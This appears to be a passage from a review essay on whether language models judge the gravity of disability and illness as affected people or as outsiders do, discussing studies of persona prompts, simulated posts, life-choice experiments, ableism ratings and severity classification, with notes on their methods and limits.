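In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on such records. They started with Mistral Small 3.1, a base model with 24 billion parameters that Mistral released in March 2025. They used data from 65,606 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, the survey in which Lucas and colleagues had traced the effects of unemployment and disability. They turned each life into text, with one line for each event giving the person's age, the year and details such as the occupation or diagnosis. Further lines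 gave the person's income for each year and their ratings of their life satisfaction and health, both from 0 to 10. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the lives and tested it on the other 20%.

In much of the testing, the model predicted the next event in a person's life from part of their history. It named the right kind of event 61.6% of the time, and got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% and 15.0% for the best conventional method. In a task more relevant to gravity, the model received only the events of a life and had to estimate the person's income and satisfaction year by year. Liu and colleagues report that its estimates of both life satisfaction and satisfaction with health dropped immediately after a diagnosis and tracked people's actual ratings over time.

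This kind of training removes much of the uncertainty about whose view a model has learned. In the panel data, the word "diabetes" appears next to the number that the person with diabetes gave that year, and the numbers from later years show how far that person recovered. A model can therefore learn how much people usually adapt, even if it was trained on no text about adaptation.

The study can't show whether Mistral needed training on the survey to predict the drop in satisfaction after a diagnosis correctly. Liu and colleagues trained the model to fill in satisfaction from events, so it had learned to reproduce that drop even though, as they emphasize, they gave it no rules about how particular events affect people. They didn't ask the original Mistral model to make the same estimates. If it had predicted a much deeper or longer drop, that would suggest that ordinary text had taught it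 something like an outsider's view, whereas a correct prediction would have shown that text alone was enough. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty about the pay gap between men and women, which their model also reproduced. They can't tell how much of it came from the survey and how much from stereotypes in Mistral's earlier training text.

The drop is also an average over very different conditions, including cancer, stroke, high blood pressure and difficulty climbing stairs. A model could get the average right while overestimating the drop for the worst conditions and underestimating it for the mildest, or the reverse.

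The same survey could supply something close to the missing outsiders, because its members have also predicted their own life satisfaction five years ahead. Odermatt and Stutzer used these predictions to show that people misjudge their future after being widowed or becoming disabled. A researcher could have both versions of Mistral, before and after the training, predict the same people's satisfaction five years later. Comparing the models' predictions with each person's own forecast and eventual rating would show whether the original model repeats the forecasters' mistakes and whether the training corrects them.

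## When models speak as the person affected

A model can also speak as the patient, and some researchers and companies now use answers to persona prompts in place of human participants. Wang and colleagues tested whether such answers sound more like the people being portrayed or like other people imitating them. This is the most direct comparison of models' first-person answers with those of both insiders and outsiders, but it concerned identity rather than the gravity of life events.

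### Imitating a person with impaired vision

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States to study 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 non-members answered as if they were members. The researchers then told 2023 versions of four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) to "speak from the perspective of" each identity and collected 100 answers to each question.

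One question was about the identity itself, for example what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in American society today. Two others were about political opinions. The disability groups were asked about immigration and climate change, because an earlier survey suggested that disability made more difference to people's views on these two topics than on five others.

The researchers deleted words that name the identity and compared the answers in six ways. Two measures count shared words and word pairs. Counting only single words, "I rely on sounds" and "I rely on friends" share three of their five different words, so the distance between them is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Two more use Sentence-BERT, a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to answers with similar meanings. For each kind of distance, one measure averages over all of a human group's answers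 and the other uses only the human answer most like the model's.

The last two measures use a rating from 1 to 5. On the identity question, the rating measured how challenging an answer made life in America seem. People rated their own answers, and GPT-3.5 rated the models'. One measure compares the average ratings. The other, the Wasserstein distance, is how far one group's ratings would have to move along the scale, on average, for their distribution to match the other group's. If one group's ratings are all 3 and the other's are split evenly between 1 and 5, the averages are equal but the Wasserstein distance is 2.

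When the models spoke as a person with impaired vision about living with it, their answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). On the two political questions, they were closer to the imitations in 27 of 48. In the other comparisons, they were closer to the insiders or there was no clear difference. All six measures use the same answers, so 18 of 24 is weaker evidence than it would be if the comparisons were independent.

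When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it couldn't fully see the images of crowds at the border and relied more on "sounds, words, and feelings described to me". This focus on vision resembles focalism, since a blind voter may well have opinions about immigration that have nothing to do with sight. But the prompt specified only that the speaker had impaired vision and lived in America, so GPT-4 had little else to draw on.

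Wang and colleagues found no similarly consistent pattern for people with ADD or ADHD, disorders of attention, and don't list them among the groups that the models misportrayed. This doesn't mean the models spoke as insiders about ADHD, because across the 16 identities, members and non-members often wrote answers that did not differ significantly from each other. Where that happens, a model's answers can hardly be closer to one group's than to the other's. The contrast does show that a result for one disability can't be generalized to all disabilities.

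The result for impaired vision is harder to interpret because the researchers' label covered blindness, low vision and colour blindness, and colour blindness is far more common than blindness. Some of the insiders may have been describing a minor nuisance, while the imitators and the models pictured someone who couldn't see. The imitators and the models would then sound like each other and unlike the insiders, even if they judged blindness accurately.

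Some participants probably also had a chatbot write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 human answers, none of them from the disability groups, and judged that a language model had written between 0 and 8 of the answers in each set. The number was 8 for people imitating a woman and 0 for women. Differences like that would make the models seem more like outsiders, because models had written some of the outsiders' answers. But 8 answers in 100 are too few to explain results as consistent as those for impaired vision.

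### Resemblance and gravity

Only eight of the 24 comparisons on the identity question used ratings of how challenging life seemed. The other 16 compared wording or meaning. A model can use an outsider's phrases and still describe a life as no worse than insiders do, so the 18 results don't show that the models overestimated how bad impaired vision is.

The ratings of difficulty are closer to a measure of gravity. Wang and colleagues report that, for race and for race combined with gender, non-members tended to make life in a group seem harder than members did, and the models made it seem harder still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members averaged 3.0, non-members 3.5 and a model 4.0. The model's position score would be (4.0 − 3.5) / (3.0 − 3.5) = −1, meaning that it is further from the members than the non-members are.

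GPT-4 exaggerated the difficulty of being a White man or White woman more than that of being a Black man or Black woman, which suggests that the models hadn't simply learned sympathy for disadvantaged groups. Part of the exaggeration may come from the grading, because GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers while people rated their own, and GPT-3.5 may have been harsher. Wang and colleagues don't describe a similar pattern for disability, so applying this one to blindness would be a guess.

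### Why a label might bring out the outsider

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that online text rarely states its author's identity. A blind woman who posts a bread recipe has no reason to mention that she is blind, so a model learns nothing from the post about how blind people write. A sighted journalist who writes about blind people does use the word "blind". When a prompt names an identity, the model draws on text that also names it, much of which was written by outsiders.

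The results for White people support this. On the question about their own identity, the models' answers as a White person were closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, the most consistent result. White Americans seldom mention being White, because they think of it as the norm, while other people do mention it, so outsiders write most of the sentences that contain the label. The same would be true of the label for people with impaired vision, but because others discuss them often. Perhaps people with ADHD name their condition more often when they write about themselves, which would explain the weaker result, but Wang and colleagues did not count how many such sentences each group wrote.

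Wang and colleagues point out that parents and carers of autistic people may call for medical treatment, while autistic people often prefer accommodation and less stigma. A model trained on thousands of posts by parents has learned from people who know autism closely but may want different things from the person they are writing about.

The explanation works less well for illnesses with their own online forums. A first-person post on a forum for dialysis patients makes its author's situation fairly clear even if it never says "as a dialysis patient". Models may learn to recognize patients from such clues. If so, the problem is partly that the prompt leads the model to draw on the wrong documents, and a different prompt might lead it to better ones.

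Wang and colleagues tried replacing labels such as "a Black man" with names distinctive of a group, such as Darnell Pierre, because names appear beside people's own writing more often than labels do. With names, the models' answers as Black men and Black women were often closer to what members of those groups wrote, though they still didn't fully match it. Names did not bring Llama 2's answers as Black men closer, and they helped less for White men and women. The researchers tested names only for these four groups, and no name would indicate that someone is blind.

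For an illness, an experimenter could instead begin the prompt the way patients begin their posts, for example with a remark about a late clinic appointment, and let the model continue. The opening would have to be neutral in tone, or the model would merely continue the mood it revealed. Other evidence suggests that such changes matter. *The Personality Trap* (2026), a study of how models generate personas, cites findings that the way a researcher sets up a persona can substantially change how stereotyped it is.

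Wang and colleagues argue that newer models will have the same problem as long as developers train them on ordinary online text to predict what is most likely to come next. Safety training is unlikely to be the only cause, because Wizard Vicuna Uncensored also had the problem even though its developer had removed moralizing replies from its training examples. Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on data that link each text to its author's identity. The German survey records that Liu and colleagues used are close to that kind of data.

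The argument that the problem persists in current models is plausible, but nobody has repeated the experiment on them. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that the self-descriptions they wrote for non-binary people were less varied than those for other genders and contained more of the words that set a group apart. Wang and colleagues also found non-binary people among the groups that models misportrayed. *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias* (Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli, 2025) used stereotypes that Reddit users had reported about themselves, and warns that a persona prompt can spread stereotypes while appearing to give a marginalized group a voice. Neither 2025 paper shows whether models judge the gravity of an event as the person affected would or as an observer would.

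### Posts that are too cheerful

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) found that language models wrote positive first-person accounts of disability. One would expect gloomy accounts if persona prompts bring out an outsider's view and outsiders think disability is worse than it is. The study prompted GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B to imagine being a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or an unspecified disability, and to write a social media post introducing themselves. Each post also had one of six second purposes, such as sharing the day's emotions or asking the community a question. Each model wrote ten posts for every combination of disability and purpose, which made 360 posts per model and 1,080 in all.

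For comparison, the researchers collected about 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums on the same conditions. Mixtral first filtered out posts that were not in the first person or whose writers did not say they had a disability, and three people then checked a random selection. The filtering matters for a comparison with insiders because relatives, doctors and scientists also write on these forums.

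A program called VADER scored each post's tone by its wording, from −1 to 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.05 as positive. Another program, trained to find signs of depression in social media posts, labelled each post as showing no, moderate or severe depression.

| Author of the posts | Positive tone | Moderate signs of depression | Severe signs of depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users with a disability | 47% | 26% | 20% |
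| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.4% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | between the other two | 0.3% | 0% |

GPT-4o mini's posts contained no signs of depression, even when it wrote as someone with depression. The depression forum doesn't fully explain the gap between these posts and the Reddit posts. Even if all 204 posts from that forum showed signs of depression, about 36% of the posts from the other five forums would have to show them too.

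The vocabulary differed as much as the tone. Words such as "community", "inclusion", "journey" and "grateful" were typical of the models, while "job", "pain", "doctor" and "money" were typical of the Reddit users. Many simulated posts also told the same story, in which a challenge led to personal growth and then acceptance, whereas many real posts described exhaustion or frustration with no particular outcome.

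The Reddit posts are not a reliable measure of how unhappy disabled people's lives are, because people often go to a forum when something has gone wrong. Riis and colleagues, by contrast, also recorded dialysis patients' moods at ordinary moments. The disability paradox is about how people rate their lives as a whole, and someone who rates theirs highly may still post only when they have a problem. The models were also asked to introduce themselves, and most people sound more cheerful doing that than complaining. A model could therefore sound much happier than the Reddit posts and still be close to what a representative survey would find.

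Counting the positive words in a post also doesn't measure how the model judges the life it describes. Mixtral's post, written as a person with depression, mentions days when it is very hard to get out of bed and sudden waves of hopelessness, then turns to resilience, self-care and reaching out for help. A program that scores vocabulary can rate such a post as positive even though it describes a serious illness.

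The researchers also had each model write 360 posts as simply "a person". Those were almost all positive too, full of hikes, homemade pasta and sunsets, so much of the cheerfulness comes from how these models write social media posts for any persona. Compared with these posts, the ones by disabled personas contained a larger share of words linked to sadness and a smaller share linked to joy in all three models. They also had less to do with careers and entertainment.

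So the models described disabled people as happier than the disabled Reddit users sounded, but less happy than the other people the models invented. It is unknown whether the second difference is too large or too small, because Bombieri and colleagues had no comparable Reddit posts by people without disabilities. They acknowledge this gap. Such posts are hard to find because hardly anyone mentions not being disabled.

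The researchers attribute the cheerfulness to post-training, in which people or safety systems may mark down negative replies about disability as offensive. They attribute the darker words to the web text used in pretraining. These are reasonable guesses, but the researchers did not test a base model to check them.

In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (Bombieri and Rospocher, 2025), models gave a gloomier picture when they filled in questionnaires as if they were particular kinds of people. According to the paper's summary, profiles of disabled people had less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. The models, which included GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, were also partly different, so the change of task may not be the only reason for the contrast. Lower life satisfaction isn't necessarily a stereotype, because the people Lucas followed also became less satisfied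 after becoming disabled. To call it bias, we would need to know that the models lowered the rating by more than real disabled people do.

### Pity and praise

Pity and idealization bias gravity ratings in opposite directions. A pitying portrayal of a blind man makes his life seem worse than he rates it, and an idealized one makes it seem better. If a model produces both, the errors could cancel out, and its mean rating could match the insiders' mean by chance.

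But the two may come from the same belief. When a stranger calls a blind man an inspiration for cooking his own dinner, the praise makes sense only if the stranger thinks blindness makes cooking dinner a feat. Critics call such stories "inspiration porn", which Bombieri and colleagues explain as portraying disabled people mainly to motivate others, rather than as people with interests of their own. The person in such a story may be happy, but the storyteller takes the condition itself to be terrible.

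The simulated posts partly fit this description. Posts by disabled personas used "victory", "determined" and "proud" more often than posts by "a person", but they also used "struggle", "battle" and "isolated" more often. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT evaluated two résumés that were identical except that one mentioned disability. ChatGPT often added overly positive remarks about the résumé that mentioned disability while subtly playing down the applicant's experience.

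Disabled people themselves have also grouped pity with praise. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) of Microsoft built 175 test prompts around twelve kinds of harm that a model can do to disabled users. Over 100 people with disabilities took part in the workshops that shaped these categories, and disabled contributors could veto any they didn't recognize as a harm. One category, "pity and glorification", treats both as ways of framing a person through their disability. Contributors reported that a pitying reply can hurt even a user who already knows not to trust the model.

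Pity was much harder to recognize in a particular reply. Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 answered every prompt, and two raters from a group of four people with experience of disability judged whether each answer was harmful or safe. Kim and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.31 overall but was 0.09 for pity, the lowest of any category. Agreement was highest on physical danger and stereotyping.

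Kim and colleagues conclude that disabled people really disagree about what counts as pity. Raters agreed more elsewhere under the same instructions, so vague guidelines seem an unlikely cause. But the category had only 11 prompts and 33 answers, divided among different pairs of raters. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the answers should get the same label, even if the raters usually agree. The kappa of 0.09 therefore suggests little more than that the judgment is difficult.

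The raters didn't always have experience of the condition they were judging, either. Between them they had experience of limited mobility, neurodiversity, mental illness and low vision, but two were assigned to each answer whatever disability it was about. Kim and colleagues found that each rater thought the categories of prompt that matched their own experience were the most harmful. A test of pity would therefore be better if it matched raters to conditions and asked them whether a reply makes the condition sound worse than it is, rather than whether it does harm.

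Two other explanations for the idealized posts don't involve an outsider's view of disability. Post-training may have made the models upbeat about everything, as the sunsets and the pasta suggest. Some insiders also tell stories of challenge, growth and acceptance. People who adapt to an illness may truthfully say that they have learned from it, so an uplifting post isn't wrong just because it would appeal to a healthy reader.

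An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking a model, in the role of the patient, how happy it is now and how happy it would be if it had never had the condition, as Riis and colleagues asked dialysis patients. A general tendency toward cheerful answers should produce high ratings on both questions, with perhaps an ordinary difference between them. A tendency to portray patients as admirable for bearing something dreadful should also produce a high rating for present happiness, but a much larger difference between the two ratings than patients give. Healthy people would also have to answer in the patient's role, as they did for Wang and colleagues, to show whether outsiders idealize patients in the same way.

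## When models choose between lives or grade how serious something is

A model that can write a cheerful post for any persona still has to favour one life when it must choose between two. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave such choices to a March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans. Each choice was between two stories, usually three to five paragraphs long, each following a fictional person from birth to death. The question was "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" In one sample story, Mia grows up poor in Tennessee, tours with her brothers' folk band, never marries, and dies of meningitis.

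The researchers started with 28 stories and varied some details at random. The person died between the ages of 60 and 90, in a year from 2000 to 2019, and had a household income within a third of what was typical for the occupation. In a quarter of the pairs, one story had an extra sentence about hardship at work, and in another randomly chosen quarter, one had an extra sentence about good health.

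The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to match American adults in age, gender, race, education and income. GPT-5.4 chose from the same pairs with a prompt describing it as an adult American. It answered once by immediately giving a single letter and once after reasoning about the stories.

### Why the commonest answer beats another person's

Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same one 61% of the time. The correlations that Abdel Haq and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. The model's choice was therefore a better predictor of a person's choice than another person's choice was.

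This doesn't require the model to know anything about the stranger. People's choices are partly chance. When the same people saw a pair again four weeks later, they chose the same story only 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that in a typical pair, 71% of people pick the more popular story. A model that always picks that story will therefore match 71% of people. Two people match only when both pick the more popular story or both pick the other one, which happens about 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59), close to the 61% observed.

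GPT-5.4 apparently identified the more popular story in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and in 92% when it reasoned, though both estimates could be off by 20 points or more. A small panel of people might do just as well. In the study by Ruder and colleagues, readers did better than GPT-4 once the researchers combined five readers' answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues had fewer than 1.5 human choices per pair on average, too few for a similar comparison.

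### Years of life, hardship and good health

The details varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how strongly each one influenced the choices. People's own weight is 1 in every row of the table.

| Difference between the stories | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Length of life | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
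| Good health | 4.69 | 3.59 |
| Year of birth | 2.37 | 0.66 |

Dividing a weight by the weight on income shows how much income the model would give up for something, compared with people. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it valued extra years of life about 45% more than people did (1.84 / 1.27 = 1.45) and avoiding hardship at work about 31% less (0.87 / 1.27 = 0.69). Neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning, it valued extra years at 2.27 times the human figure, a statistically significant difference, and avoiding hardship at 1.75 times. Reasoning made the model better at guessing which life people preferred but worse at matching how much they valued its parts. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model towards the most noticeable features of a story.

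The health figures are too uncertain to show that the model exaggerates the importance of health, though they point that way. The extra sentence about health was mild, saying in Mia's story only that she took care of herself and was seldom ill. It had so little measurable effect on people that the true weight they give health could be anything from below zero to nearly four times the estimate. The experiment didn't vary disability, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 would give up more than people would to avoid a life with paraplegia.

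The researchers also estimated what each of the 28 stories was worth in income, apart from the details that varied. GPT-5.4 generally gave higher values to the stories that people valued more. People's valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's valuations when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned. But the stories differed in marriage, children, work and cause of death all at once, and 28 stories are too few to work out how much a failed adoption, for example, lowered the value of a life.

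The order of the two stories affected GPT-5.4's direct answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Randomizing the order largely removes this problem, but an experimenter who always put the life with the disability second could easily mistake an order effect for a judgment about disability.

### Agreement with people who had not lived these lives

The respondents were mostly outsiders choosing between lives they had to imagine, such as that of a touring folk musician. A widow might recognize part of a story from her own life, but the analysis doesn't compare people who had been through an event with people who hadn't. GPT-5.4's agreement with the respondents therefore shows only that it matches outsiders when asked to choose between lives.

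That doesn't put the model at 0 on the position score, because the score also depends on the insiders' choices. If people who had lived like Mia made the same choices as everyone else, a model that matched the public would match them too. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain whether models recover what people want or copy their biases. If Americans overestimate how much childlessness would lower their happiness, for example, a model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce the overestimate.

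The study largely avoids the problem of the model reciting the human results, since the researchers questioned it before they published them. The same design could test judgments of gravity if one story in a pair mentioned the loss of a leg at thirty, and people who had lost a leg made the choices alongside people who hadn't.

### What a patient's earlier choices change

Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 the age, gender, marital status and number of children of the person whose choice it was predicting, and then added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as longevity, work and risk. Neither step improved the predictions much. One possible reason is that people of the same age and gender want different things. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, 2024) found that demographic characteristics explained only a small part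 of the variation in how 874 people valued health.

A person's earlier choices are more useful, as Cheng and colleagues found with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. They built 50 synthetic patients from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy. In a further experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. It predicted choices better when the two treatments differed more noticeably.

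The earlier choices let the model infer what a particular patient cares about. If a patient has repeatedly accepted poor health in return for a better chance of long survival, GPT-4 can continue the pattern without judging how bad cancer is. The 70% therefore shows that the model can pick up an insider's preferences from examples, but not that it had learned them from its training text. The 53% is more relevant to that question, and it is barely better than chance.

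Cheng and colleagues compare GPT-4's accuracy to that of surrogate decision makers, who choose on a patient's behalf. Surrogates usually have to rely on knowing the patient rather than on 28 recorded answers, so similar accuracy doesn't mean similar understanding. A statistical method may do as well as GPT-4. Schneider worked out a personal set of health values for each respondent, which predicted 78% of their choices on three questions he had set aside. His respondents and questions were different, so this is only a rough benchmark.

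This test measured GPT-4 against the patients' own preferences, though the synthetic patients may have been more consistent than real ones. It didn't include choices by people who had never had cancer, so we can't tell whether GPT-4's mistakes leaned towards what healthy people would choose.

### Standard health states

The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire would be an obvious basis for testing how models judge the gravity of health problems. Its answers can describe 3,125 health states, and many countries have published the public's value for every one. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* reports interviews in 2023 with 1,200 adults, who each valued ten states by time trade-off. The resulting value for the worst state is −0.567, and a value below zero means that the public considers the state worse than being dead.

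A brief search found no study in which a language model valued these states, so there are no model values to compare with the public's or patients'. The closest use of a model is in *Utilizing LLMs to Enhance Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, which describes how researchers had GPT-4o read what 1,977 members of the Dutch coeliac association wrote about the disease's effect on their lives. They were looking for aspects of health that the EQ-5D-5L leaves out, which could help with the problem of thin descriptions but doesn't measure how bad a model judges the disease to be.

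A researcher testing a model could take the outsiders' values from the published set, but insiders' values would be harder to get. In the worst state, a person can't walk, wash or do any usual activities, and has extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression. Hardly anyone in that state could sit through an interview about trading years of life. The test would probably have to use less severe states, with patients valuing the same descriptions as the public.

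Models could recite published values here too, but the British figures offer a partial check. Anxiety or depression and problems with usual activities lower the value of a health state more in the new set than in the 1990s set, although both sets give the worst state almost the same value. A model whose values closely matched the older set would probably be recalling published figures.

### Remarks that disabled people judged less harshly

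Receiving an insulting or condescending remark can also be more or less serious. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate, from 0 to 10, how ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) online comments were. The 100 English comments came from disabled people's first-hand accounts, and 85 of them were ableist. Eight models, four American and four Indian, rated the same comments.

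| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people in the United States | 6.47 | 1.12 |
| Disabled people in India | 6.97 | 2.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 8.98 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.32 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.61 | 0.70 |
| Nanda | 7.04 | 2.29 |
| Gajendra | 6.98 | 3.91 |
| Krutrim 2 | 6.37 | 0.13 |
| Airavata | 4.01 | 1.18 |

All four American models rated the ableist comments higher than either group of disabled people did. Three of the four rated the harmless comments lower than both groups did, so those three weren't harsher about everything. Part of the gap may come from disagreement among people. If four people rate a remark 9 and a fifth sees nothing wrong with it and rates it 1, their average is 7.4, but a model that gives the most common rating will give 9.

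Phutane and Vashistha conclude that the Indian models underrated harm. The separate toxicity ratings they collected for each comment fit this conclusion. On ableism, however, only Airavata's ratings were far below the Indian participants' average, while Nanda's and Gajendra's matched it almost exactly.

The models' ratings were judged against those of the people affected, who disagreed among themselves. Americans rated "It's amazing how positive you are!" at 5.28, while Indians, many of whom took such remarks as encouragement, rated it at 1.63. Americans rated "Are you sure your partner loves you?" at 0.67 because they thought it rude but not specifically about disability. Indians rated it at 8.13 and said it could make a person fear being a burden. A model can't match both groups on remarks like these. Telling the models to consider the Indian context didn't significantly change most models'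 ratings.

Language mattered more. The American models mostly rated comments as less harmful in Hindi than in English, although the Indian participants' ratings didn't differ significantly between the two. For example, the models rated "What is wrong with you?" at 8.32 for toxicity in English and 3.17 in Hindi. So a model that agrees with insiders in English may not agree with them in another language.

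The study had no non-disabled raters, so we can't tell whether the American models' high ratings reflect an outsider's exaggeration. Participants also didn't need to have the disability a remark was about, so a blind person might have rated a remark about ADHD. And judging a remark severely doesn't imply a severe view of the disability, since a model that condemns "I would kill myself if I was disabled like you" may be rejecting the idea that a disabled life is terrible.

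### Professionals as the standard

In Poland, official boards decide whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term help because they can't live independently. A positive decision can entitle the family to substantial support. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) asked 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to make this decision for fictional people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, and to rate how well each person functioned from 1 to 5.

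The models answered "yes" about 3.6 times on average, apparently out of ten cases, compared with 3.7 for physicians and 5.4 for psychologists. Physicians and psychologists had rated the people's level of functioning similarly, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about what counts as a need. When asked what "basic life needs" meant, most physicians talked about eating, dressing and getting around, while most psychologists also included communication and relationships. Most of the models gave definitions like the physicians'.

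Wodziński and colleagues asked each of the seven models three times and seem to have counted each run separately in their statistics. Repeated answers from one model aren't independent, so the difference between models and psychologists is less certain than the reported significance suggests. They also found no significant change in anyone's decisions when a description put the bad news first or came with a photograph of an unhappy person, but with so few participants they could have missed an effect.

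The researchers, who are all neurodivergent, compared the models only with professionals and didn't treat either profession's answers as correct. No autistic people or parents assessed the cases. Even if they had, their answers would not have measured gravity directly, because a person can need daily help and still be happy with her life. So although the models granted support sparingly, they didn't necessarily judge autism to be less bad than psychologists did.

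Professional judgment plays an even larger part in *Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification*, by Ghasemnejad, Argha and colleagues (2026). Laboratories that test couples for inherited conditions have to decide which ones are severe enough to include. The researchers built a system around GPT-4o that looks up medical abstracts and assigns features of genetic disease to four tiers of severity. The tiers come from earlier surveys of 192 health professionals:

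| Tier | Main kinds of feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death in infancy, childhood or adolescence; intellectual disability |
| 2 | Shortened adult life; impaired mobility; malformed internal organs |
| 3 | Impaired sight, hearing or touch; weakened immunity or cancer; mental illness; unusual physical features |
| 4 | Infertility; anything from tier 3 that doesn't affect quality of life |

The system chose the right category for 90.4% of 898 features that experts had labelled, compared with 73.2% for the same model without the abstracts. One curator proposed each label and two geneticists then accepted or rejected it, which probably produced more agreement than if the geneticists had labelled the features independently.

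The 90.4% is very weak evidence of how grave GPT-4o considers these conditions. The model decides that a feature is, say, a form of impaired mobility, and a fixed rule then puts it in tier 2. The rules count every feature in the first two tiers as harming quality of life, so the system would have to classify impaired mobility as harmful even if the medical literature reported that people with it were content with their lives. The model has some discretion only in tier 3, where it judges, for example, that a cleft lip or palate affects quality of life and thick eyebrows don't.

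Ghasemnejad and colleagues recognize that parents may weigh conditions differently from professionals. They cite a survey in which 320 expectant women and their partners gave a shortened life more weight than intellectual disability, whereas the professionals' tiers treat the two alike. Because the rules are separate from the model, a screening programme could use parents' rankings instead without rerunning the model. But most expectant parents are outsiders too, and people who live with the conditions might rank them differently again.

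The choice of ranking could influence real decisions. Ghasemnejad and colleagues cite another survey, of 64 couples at risk of having an affected child. Among couples whose condition was severe or profound under the professionals' scheme, 76% had taken or planned some reproductive action, compared with 22% of those whose condition was moderate.

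## What each result would show about learning gravity from text

Even a clear result from an adequate test would support the conclusions people may draw from it only with further assumptions. If the model gives outsiders' answers, they may conclude that nobody can learn from text how bad an illness or a loss is. If it matches insiders, they may conclude that nobody needs to live through such things to know how bad they are. Setting out each argument in steps shows what the further assumptions are.

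### If the model gives outsiders' answers

1. The model judges the conditions to be about as bad as outsiders think they are.
2. Insiders' reports measure how bad the conditions really are, so the outsiders are wrong.
3. The model learned about the conditions from text.
4. If the text had conveyed how bad they are, the model would have learned this and would say so when asked.
5. So the text does not convey how bad they are.

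The opposite argument also needs the claim that insiders' reports measure gravity, and philosophers dispute it more than any other step.

Results from several ways of asking would need to support the claim that the model judges as outsiders do, because a model may have learned the patients' view from text without using it in its own judgment.

Language models learn mostly from text. Developers also train many of them on pictures and sound, but these probably add little about what the third year of dialysis is like. The later training in how to reply matters more. If a base model matched patients and the chatbot made from it matched the public, the text would have conveyed the patients' view and the later training would have masked it.

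The weakest step is the assumption that a model's answers reveal everything it has learned. The training text contains both insiders' testimony and outsiders' opinions, so when a model answers as an outsider would, the cause may be the wording of the question rather than a failure to learn the insiders' view. A prompt that names the condition, for example, may favour outsiders' writing, since patients often don't mention the condition in their own.

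### What people do with a stranger's report

Psychologists have tested how well human outsiders use testimony. In 2009 Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues asked female students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the women who had only the rating made errors half as large. All the women received the missing information before the date, so differences in what they knew when they met the man can't explain the result.

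In another experiment, 88 students wrote a story and expected someone to sort them into one of three personality types based on it. Half read descriptions of the types and predicted how each label would make them feel. The others made their predictions knowing only how one earlier student had felt after getting the least flattering label. The researchers then gave everyone that label. The students who had relied on the earlier student's reaction had made prediction errors 63% smaller than the other group's.

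Three quarters of the women wrongly thought the profile and photograph would have given the better forecast, and 84% would have preferred them for predicting a future date. The researchers replicated their results in Korea, according to a grant report to the National Science Foundation. People also believed that a friend's report was more useful than a stranger's, though the two were equally useful.

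A report of how someone felt can be so useful because it includes the effects of things nobody thought to describe. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, describe an earlier experiment in which people received a prize and then had to do a tedious task. Forecasters who knew what the prize was predicted their own feelings poorly, apparently because they pictured the prize and overlooked the task. Those who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted accurately, because that person's rating reflected the tedium.

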